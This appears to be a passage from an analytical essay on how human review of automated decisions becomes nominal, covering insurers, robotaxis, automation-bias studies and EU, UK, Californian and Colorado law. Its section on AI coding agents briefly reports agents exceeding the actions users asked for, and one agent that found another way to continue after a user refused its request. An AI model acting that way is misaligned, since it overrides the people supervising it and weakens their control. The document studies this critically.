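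SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that in June 2021 Amazon began to average each worker's "time off task" over a longer period, which the head of its consumer business said would provide "more signal and less noise". This may have helped more workers than a conscientious manager could, because it changed everyone's warnings at once. It also suggests that the old measure had been flagging people who did not deserve it, and that Amazon did not want to rely on managers to identify them.

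### From two operators to one

The human in a self-driving test car has to pay attention continuously. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. She was on the loop, meaning that her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to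 prevent false alarms.

An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and the investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her. She looked up about a second before the impact.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to monitor the system and record events. About five months before the crash, it cut the second position and gave the remaining operator both jobs, reasoning that better tools had made record-keeping easier. The change roughly halved the number of operators needed for each mile of testing, but it left nobody in the car to notice when the operator stopped watching the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked the footage.

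The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and failing to guard against complacency, and it criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She came close to being a "liability sponge", since she alone was sentenced for a crash that Uber's decisions had contributed to.

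### One person for dozens of cars

Commercial robotaxis have nobody behind the wheel. Staff at a remote centre respond when a car sends a request for help, for example by confirming that it can drive around an obstacle. In 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. In February 2026 its competitor Waymo told a US senator that it had around 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Each assistant would cover fewer cars on the road than that, because some of the fleet is always charging or parked.

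These numbers don't by themselves show that the oversight is nominal. Cruise said its cars needed help 2 to 4 percent of the time, so if requests arrived evenly, one person could in theory serve 25 to 50 cars. But nobody would be watching most of the cars most of the time, so a remote assistant would usually miss a car that makes a mistake without requesting help, as the Uber car did.

Requests for human confirmation don't always arrive evenly. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars asked for confirmation at dark junctions at the same time. The company acknowledged that the backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion. A ratio of staff to cars that works on an ordinary day can fail in an emergency, when people are most likely to need the oversight.

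### How organisations hollow out review

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that human review can become nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The cases above suggest at least six ways in which an organisation can take these away:

| Method | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Less time per case | Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds, according to company documents; Stephan averaged about a minute |
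| Larger batches | Cigna's doctors could deny 50 claims at once |
| Less authority | UnitedHealth's program allegedly overrode doctors; Stephan only signed for foreclosures that others had decided on |
| Targets that punish disagreement | UnitedHealth staff reportedly had to stay within 1 percent of the program's prediction |
| Only the machine's summary | Cigna's doctors saw codes and basic claim details without the patient's file |
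| One person for more systems or tasks | Uber gave one operator two jobs; remote assistants cover dozens of robotaxis |

Targets can affect even reviewers who are determined to do the job properly. Debby Day reviewed requests for treatment at Cigna for nearly 15 years, in a part of the business where doctors did open the file. She told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that files prepared by nurses increasingly contained errors. In the case of a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which would otherwise almost certainly have led to a denial.

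This checking took time, and Day cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues. Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent, and Day said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. She said some colleagues kept up by denying requests quickly. Her account is one side of a dispute with her employer. But a speed target can encourage denials even if nobody asks for them, because when a nurse has already recommended a denial, a doctor can agree in a few seconds, while disagreeing means reading the records and writing an explanation.

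Some of these methods have to be deliberate. Somebody has to ask for a button that denies 50 claims, and somebody has to build it. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that the team "thought it might fall into a legal gray zone" and sent it to the company's lawyers, who approved it. Uber also chose to remove the second operator, although nothing suggests that it wanted the remaining one to stop paying attention.

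Time per case can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Foreclosures rose sharply after 2007, so a company that kept the same number of signers would have given each of them more to sign. GMAC must still have tolerated a process in which signers swore to things they had not checked. In Poland, the low rate of overrides seems mostly unplanned, since the ministry gave clerks the power to disagree but apparently not the time or confidence to use it. There is too little evidence to tell whether the same is true of Amazon.

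These cases are a biased sample. They came to light because journalists obtained internal records, a lawyer questioned a signer under oath, a campaign group published official figures, or somebody died. Most organisations never face such scrutiny. The sample favours extreme, well-documented cases, such as a doctor who denies 60,000 claims a month, and leaves out the reviewer who spends five minutes on each file without really thinking. It also favours the United States, where people who sue can force companies to hand over documents, although a Dutch appeal court reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about Uber's review of drivers it had removed from its app.

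Successful reviews are also missing from these cases, because a doctor who reads the file and overturns a bad recommendation rarely makes the news. The cases show that organisations can reduce review to a signature at very large scale for years, but not how common this is. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying people who work with AI systems about how often they override or go along with the systems' outputs, and observing some of these people at work.

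## Why do reviewers who try to do the job still approve errors?

A firm that allows ten minutes per case, hands over the full file and welcomes disagreement may still find that its reviewers approve many of the software's mistakes. Such a firm is not evading the rule, unlike one whose doctors sign denials in batches. A heavier fine might persuade a firm to pay for more reading time, but it can't make people good at spotting rare errors.

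### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation and industrial control rooms long before modern AI. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for a person's attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

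*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. Suppose a bank's software misreads an applicant's income and recommends a loan. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following the recommendation even though a payslip in the file shows the real figure. If the reviewer doesn't examine a forged payslip because the software failed to flag it, that is an error of omission.

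The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Experiments have produced very different estimates of its strength.

One of the largest estimates of how much wrong suggestions mislead reviewers comes from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures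 were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Part of the gap probably reflects help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

Medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did much better. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above or below 25. The rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher, because the 560 include assessments where it was right.

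*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it can't show how often people miss a problem because the machine didn't mention it.

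The order in which people see the software's answer and form their own may explain some of these differences. The pathology experts had committed to an estimate before they saw the machine's, whereas a reviewer under a human-in-the-loop rule usually sees the software's answer first. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the output might help, but it uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

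Having the software explain its advice is a cheaper but unreliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that such explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI advice.

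### When errors are rare

Suppose a program makes one error in every 500 cases. A reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 99.8 percent of the time. If the reviewer sees 200 cases a day, an error appears about once every two and a half days. If errors arrive at random, there are none on about two days in three and none in about one working week in seven.

A reviewer who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If one case in 500 contains an error, the reviewer has to read for about 20 hours, on average, to come across one. On most days, a reviewer who approved every case unread would make the same decisions as one who read carefully, so neither the reviewer nor the manager gets any sign that the reviewer's attention has slipped. The reviewer may never hear about a missed error either, especially if the person it harmed doesn't complain.

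Kasneci and Kasneci call the resulting over-reliance "calibration debt", and warn that it may first become visible in a case with serious consequences.

Experiments can't easily reproduce a job in which the software is nearly always right. In the mammogram study, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong. To show a reviewer 12 errors at a rate of one in 500, a researcher would need 6,000 cases, or 30 full days of work. Laboratory results may therefore understate how much reviewers' attention fades on the job.

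An earlier experiment, reported in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether better software makes people try less. The paper starts with a model of a recruiter who gets a machine's signal about a candidate. The recruiter can follow the signal or spend effort C to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1. If P is the probability that the candidate is good, given the signal, the effort is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

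Suppose C is 0.1. If the machine's signal puts P at 0.8, the recruiter reads the application and makes the right decision. If a more precise machine puts P at 0.95, the recruiter accepts its answer and is wrong one time in twenty. The more precise machine leads to worse decisions here, although a perfect one would not need a recruiter.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each had a correct answer. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time or always, and they knew how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, and followed its recommendations less often.

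The evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI also made better decisions is weak. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker AI and 74.4 percent with the stronger one. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. The instructions also praised the stronger AI more warmly, so recruiters may have relaxed because of the praise rather than the AI's accuracy.

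Later work supports the general worry about over-reliance more than it supports the idea that worse software produces better decisions. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with management consultants. On a task chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it reached the right answer less often than those who worked without it.

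### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task itself, for example by editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before they act, which puts the user in the loop dozens or hundreds of times a day. Developers can record every answer, so the data on how users respond is unusually good.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve most of them. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they pay more attention when they have a substantial choice.

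Anthropic also measured whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might be more careful. Anthropic published the results when it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people do. Still, the decline during a session is consistent with habit or fatigue.

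Many users choose not to be asked for approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users automatically approved all actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening, and they interrupted it more often than beginners did, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent.

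Anthropic interprets this shift as a sign of growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. Refusing may also seem pointless. One practitioner turned down several requests, but the agent found another way to continue.

The requests can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run a script called "setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

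Reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough to prevent errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action separately let through 40.3 percent of those seven. Another group first set general rules about spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group let through about 60 percent of the seven actions.

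Most of the rules people wrote only told the agent to ask, and when it asked, people said yes. Some may have been happy with the extra actions, so not every approval was a mistake. But the result suggests that the number of requests doesn't explain all the mistaken approvals.

Reviewing an agent's finished code should allow more thought than approving one command. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

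Yu and colleagues think that habituation, in which scrutiny fades with repetition, best explains this pattern. They acknowledge that the agents were updated during the study and that the study had no direct measure of code quality. Better code would earn more approvals and need fewer comments, so the data cannot rule out that reviewers were responding sensibly to improvements in the code. Even the experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions, so they were not simply rubber-stamping them.

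### Can review make decisions worse?

A reviewer who isn't complacent can still do harm by changing correct decisions. The risk grows as software becomes more accurate than the people who check it. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI describes a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

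The study tested the system and the physicians separately, so it doesn't show what would happen if physicians reviewed the system's diagnoses. If they always replaced its diagnosis with their own, accuracy on the hard cases would fall to 36 percent. If they overruled it only when it was wrong and they were right, accuracy would be at least 83 percent and could in principle reach 100. The result depends on how well physicians can tell when to overrule the system.

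Other studies suggest that people often can't tell when to follow an AI's advice and when to reject it. Dell'Acqua's stronger AI alone would have been right 85 percent of the time, about ten percentage points more than the recruiters who used it. In the pathology experiment, AI advice corrected 29 wrong judgements but made 38 correct ones wrong. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. These results fit the larger review cited by Wilson and colleagues, in which humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

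Accurate software is hard for a reviewer to improve on. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of the software's errors, which would be very good by the standards of these experiments, but also overrides 1 percent of its correct decisions.

| Software's error rate | Accuracy without review | Accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 97.1% |
| 1 in 50 | 98% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 500 | 99.8% | 99.0% |
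| 1 in 5,000 | 99.98% | 99.0% |

This reviewer improves accuracy only if the software is wrong more than about once in 80 cases. If it is wrong once in 500 cases, the reviewer introduces about six new errors for each one they catch. Review could still be worthwhile if the software's errors did much more harm than the reviewer's. For example, the software's error might be a false accusation of fraud, while the reviewer's might be an override that lets a small overpayment stand.

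The table also helps explain why review probably did some good in Michigan, where the unemployment agency's software was usually wrong when it acted alone. A law that requires review of every system, good or bad, will help in places like Michigan but may reduce accuracy elsewhere.

These results could improve if physicians worked with AI differently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which a language model modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting that the benefits are larger when physicians are trained in AI or use it as part of a collaborative process.

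Accuracy is one reason to involve a person, and giving the people affected a hearing is another. A hearing can bring in facts that were never in the software's data, such as a letter having gone to the wrong address, which makes an override more likely to be right. This is a good argument for letting people contest a decision, but a reviewer who only rereads the software's inputs doesn't provide a hearing.

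Holding reviewers responsible is harder to justify. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful human control combines understanding, the power to intervene and responsibility traceable to a person. A physician who can't tell whether a diagnosis is right has the power to change it but not the understanding to use that power well. Holding this physician responsible may only create another "liability sponge" and what Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of human control.

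People may also notice rare failures that follow a pattern if they look at many cases together. Suppose one applicant in 500 has a double-barrelled surname, and a software update causes the program to reject all of them. Its overall accuracy could still be 99.8 percent. A reviewer who sees one such case every two or three days might correct each one and never spot the pattern, whereas somebody who looked at a month of rejections together could find it quickly. Gaube and colleagues recommend this kind of review, using data collected over days or weeks, in addition to checking individual decisions. It requires people with time and access to the whole system, but it doesn't require anyone to sign off on every case.

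### What cost pressure adds

A firm can spend less on review without faking it by giving reviewers more cases, letting their skills decline or hiring people with less training. Each of these makes honest mistakes more likely.

The simplest way for a firm to save money on review is to give each reviewer more cases. If a reviewer's load rises from 200 cases to 400 in an eight-hour day, the time for each falls from 2.4 minutes to 1.2. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure did not give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Having less time makes any output harder to verify. If the firm also gives reviewers other duties, those duties compete with review for their attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey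 found complacency under such conditions.

Reviewers can lose skill even if their workload stays the same. A loan officer who has spent three years approving the software's assessments may no longer know what a good assessment should include. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers regularly do the work they review without AI, and that firms rotate them between assisted and unassisted work.

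In the earlier example of a company that spends $10 million a year on real review, setting aside one day in ten for unassisted practice would add about $1.1 million a year, minus whatever the practice work was worth. A manager under pressure to cut costs would find the practice easy to drop, because skills fade slowly and the errors that would reveal the loss are rare.

Less-trained reviewers are also cheaper, but they seem more likely to accept errors. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists were less than half as likely as very experienced ones to give a correct rating when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that the odds of automation bias were about 91 percent lower among residents with more training. With so few participants, the size of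 the effect is very uncertain, but its direction matches the mammogram results.

Experienced reviewers may also become harder to find. Junior staff have usually learned to judge difficult cases by working through many ordinary ones, which are the cases firms are most likely to give to software. A firm that stops training juniors saves money immediately and can rely on its existing reviewers for years. When they retire, it may be unable to hire good reviewers for what it is used to paying.

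## Can firms escape through the wording of the law?

Good reviewers cost money, so a firm has reason to ask its lawyers whether the law requires one. The answer often depends on which decisions the law covers. If its duties apply only to fully automated decisions, a firm may be able to avoid them by having a nominal reviewer sign each decision.

How much a firm gains by adding a nominal reviewer depends on the duties it avoids. In the earlier example, a real review cost $10 and a nominal one about 17 cents. Suppose a law covers only fully automated decisions and requires a real review whenever the affected person asks for one. If 1 percent of people ask, obeying the law costs an average of 10 cents per decision, which is less than the nominal review. If 5 percent ask, obeying costs 50 cents, and the nominal reviewer saves the firm 33 cents per decision. The two options cost the same when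 about one person in 60 asks.

A nominal reviewer is worth far more to a firm if the law forbids full automation altogether, because the firm's honest alternatives are then to pay $10 for every case or to stop using the software.

### "Solely" in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to a ban on fully automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still fully automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

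In guidance that Wagner quotes, the European data protection authorities wrote that a firm "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". They said that an employee who routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result doesn't count as human involvement. They therefore rejected a literal reading of the law, under which a firm could avoid these provisions by having a clerk press a key after the software has decided. Guidance does not bind judges, however, so the courts had to decide how much a human had to do.

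The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related way of avoiding the law in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision about her, because the bank had decided whether to lend.

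If the court had accepted this, the woman would have had little protection from either company. The bank could have said that its own staff made the decision, and it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew how the score was calculated, but could have said that it only supplied information. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

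The ruling makes it harder for firms to escape the law by splitting a decision between two of them, and shifts attention from whether a human was present to how much the score mattered. But firms can still argue about whether a decision relied "strongly" on the score. SCHUFA responded that its scores were important to most of its customers but not usually decisive on their own. Testing that claim would require the banks' records of how often they lent to people with poor scores.

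In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more directly at the human's role, in a case about several drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app over alleged fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges did not accept it, because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic and had not explained what qualifications they had. Nobody had heard the drivers in person either.

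In a related case, Ola, another ride-hailing company, deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips its software classified as invalid. The lower court found that no human took part in those deductions, so Article 22 clearly covered them. Ola would have had a better defence if it had paid someone to approve the deductions, although after the Uber judgment that person would have needed to do more than approve them.

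The Uber judgment is encouraging for supporters of human-in-the-loop rules because Uber had to substantiate its claim that humans had made the decisions. However, the drivers had to sue, and the appeal ruling came more than two years after they filed their claim. They mainly won a right to information about how Uber had reached its decisions. Six months later, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not complying properly.

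### A duty to oversee

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act applies its duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Adding a human reviewer doesn't make a system any less high-risk.

Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that build these systems. They must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

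Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The overseer doesn't necessarily have to approve each decision. A bank could therefore appoint one well-trained employee to oversee software that handles a million applications, and have respectable paperwork to show a regulator. Whether that oversight was effective would depend on what the employee had time to look at.

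A firm can also keep a system on the Act's list out of the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This can apply if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, improves something a human has already done, or looks for patterns in past human decisions without replacing the human assessment. The company that builds the system makes this judgement itself, but must document its reasons and register the system.

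A vendor has an incentive to describe a tool that sorts job applications as "preparatory" so that it isn't classed as high-risk. But the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, which most software that scores individuals does. This rule works better than a test based on the human's role, because the software still profiles applicants even if the vendor promises that a recruiter will read the results.

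### "Meaningful" involvement in the United Kingdom

In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

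This puts into the statute what European regulators had only put into guidance. A clerk who approves software outputs without reading them should fail the test. But the statute doesn't list what reviewers must know, read or be able to change, so a firm whose reviewers spend 40 seconds on each case can't be sure whether they pass.

The same Act also relaxed the rules on decisions made by machine alone. British firms may now make most significant decisions this way, provided that they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. Firms now have less to gain from pretending that a human was involved, but this is partly because the law no longer requires real review in advance for most decisions.

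### California's two laws

California has defined the human's role in more detail. Under privacy regulations that take effect on 1 January 2027, large businesses have duties when they use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, the regulations cover a tool only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, they must:

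- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A lender that meets this test doesn't have to tell applicants about the tool before using it, let them opt out or appeal to a human, or explain afterwards how the tool assessed them. This is a considerable saving, and the lender itself decides, at least initially, whether its reviewers meet the test.

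The test would clearly exclude Cigna's doctors if they worked as ProPublica described, since they had no patient files to analyse. It would be less useful against a lender that prepared its paperwork carefully. The lender could send its reviewers on a half-day course and write in their job descriptions that they may overturn any output. The second condition, which concerns what happens in each case, would still apply, but the regulations set no minimum time for a review. A reviewer who opens an applicant's bank statement for ten seconds can claim to have reviewed other information, and an investigator would have to show that the reviewer hadn't analysed it.

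An earlier draft would have left less room for evasion because it also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The privacy agency dropped that wording in 2025. Under the narrower version, a business can avoid the rules just as well with a nominal reviewer whose role is well documented as with a careful one.

California's Senate Bill 947 applies when an employer relies "solely" or "primarily" on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). An employer can still use software without meeting either condition if it gives the software less weight than a manager's opinion.

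Employers have a strong incentive to describe the manager's opinion as the main reason for a dismissal. SmarterArticles reports that the worker gets a written notice after the decision if the employer relied primarily on software. If the employer decides that software wasn't the primary basis, the worker gets no notice under this law and may never learn that software played a part. The workers with the best reason to challenge the employer's classification are therefore the least likely to find out about it. The Legislature's previous bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have required employers to disclose their systems to workers in advance.

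Employers that admit to relying primarily on software must have a person corroborate the output. According to an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, prepared for the California Legislature, the supporting information could include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's output, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the software's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

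This requires more than a signature, because the reviewer needs supporting evidence. However, a reviewer who looks for support will often find some. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker as unproductive and has already issued three warnings, which are in the personnel file. A reviewer could cite those warnings as corroboration, even though they come from the same software and the same scanner data. Interviewing the worker's supervisor would be a much better check, but it would take half an hour, and nothing in the published summaries suggests that an employer must use better evidence when weaker evidence is quicker to get.

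Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can seek the penalties of up to $500 per violation. Workers cannot sue under the law, so they could not make a company back up its account of human review in court, the way the Amsterdam drivers did.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to reversing the usual incentive. It applies when a tool "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), this means the tool's output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

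A tool still meets this definition when a human makes the final decision, because its output can influence that person. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that this sets a much lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace". CCIA is right, and the lower threshold is the main reason a nominal reviewer is less useful to firms in Colorado.

Influence is hard to prove, though. A recruiter who saw a score of 91 may say, and believe, that it made no difference. In August 2026 the Department therefore proposed to presume influence, and asked for comments on two versions of the rule:

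| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is trivial if | its impact was only trifling or incidental | it was not a substantial factor |
| Other factors mattered more | not enough by itself to make the output trivial | the output may count as trivial if they mattered significantly more |
| Evidence that could rebut the presumption | the person recorded a judgement before seeing the output, or never saw it | the person independently reviewed other substantial information, with the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis |

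Under Standard 1, an employer could protect itself by having managers write down their opinion before they open the score. This fits the experimental evidence fairly well, since people who commit to an answer first may be harder to mislead. Under Standard 2, a manager can look at the score, read the work samples with that score in mind, and still claim an independent review. The law blog Byte Back (2026) said firms would find it easier to satisfy Standard 2 and argue that their tools fell outside the Act.

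By October the Department had chosen Standard 2. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce but objected to the presumption. In that draft, the presumption applied whenever a decision-maker reviewed an output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that it would therefore apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the software, so the rule "penalizes accuracy" and removes part of the incentive to use human review at all.

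Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't show influence. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and only the employer has any. An applicant can't show that a recruiter skimmed the file. The objection is stronger for small firms, which may review carefully without keeping records.

### The hiring example

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main passages. The rules presume that an output influenced a decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Employers can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided:

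- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had the relevant expertise;
- made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

Time was not on the August list for either standard. The addition is important because a firm can give an employee authority and expertise on paper, but it can't easily pretend that somebody read 200 applications in an hour. The role of disagreement with the software seems to have changed too. In the August and October drafts, the presumption arose only if the decision matched the software's output, whereas in Staney's account the employer can offer a mismatch as evidence.

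In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence.

A rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions would treat these two managers alike, since a human made the final choice both times. California's privacy test should distinguish between them too, but it lets the employer start from the position that its own manager was involved, whereas in Colorado the employer starts from the position that the score mattered.

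The question becomes more complicated when most candidates never reach the manager. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* mentions an employer whose software selects 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The manager's interview notes don't cover the other 77. Reading their applications properly, at ten minutes each, would take about 13 hours and cost $770 at the $60 an hour used earlier.

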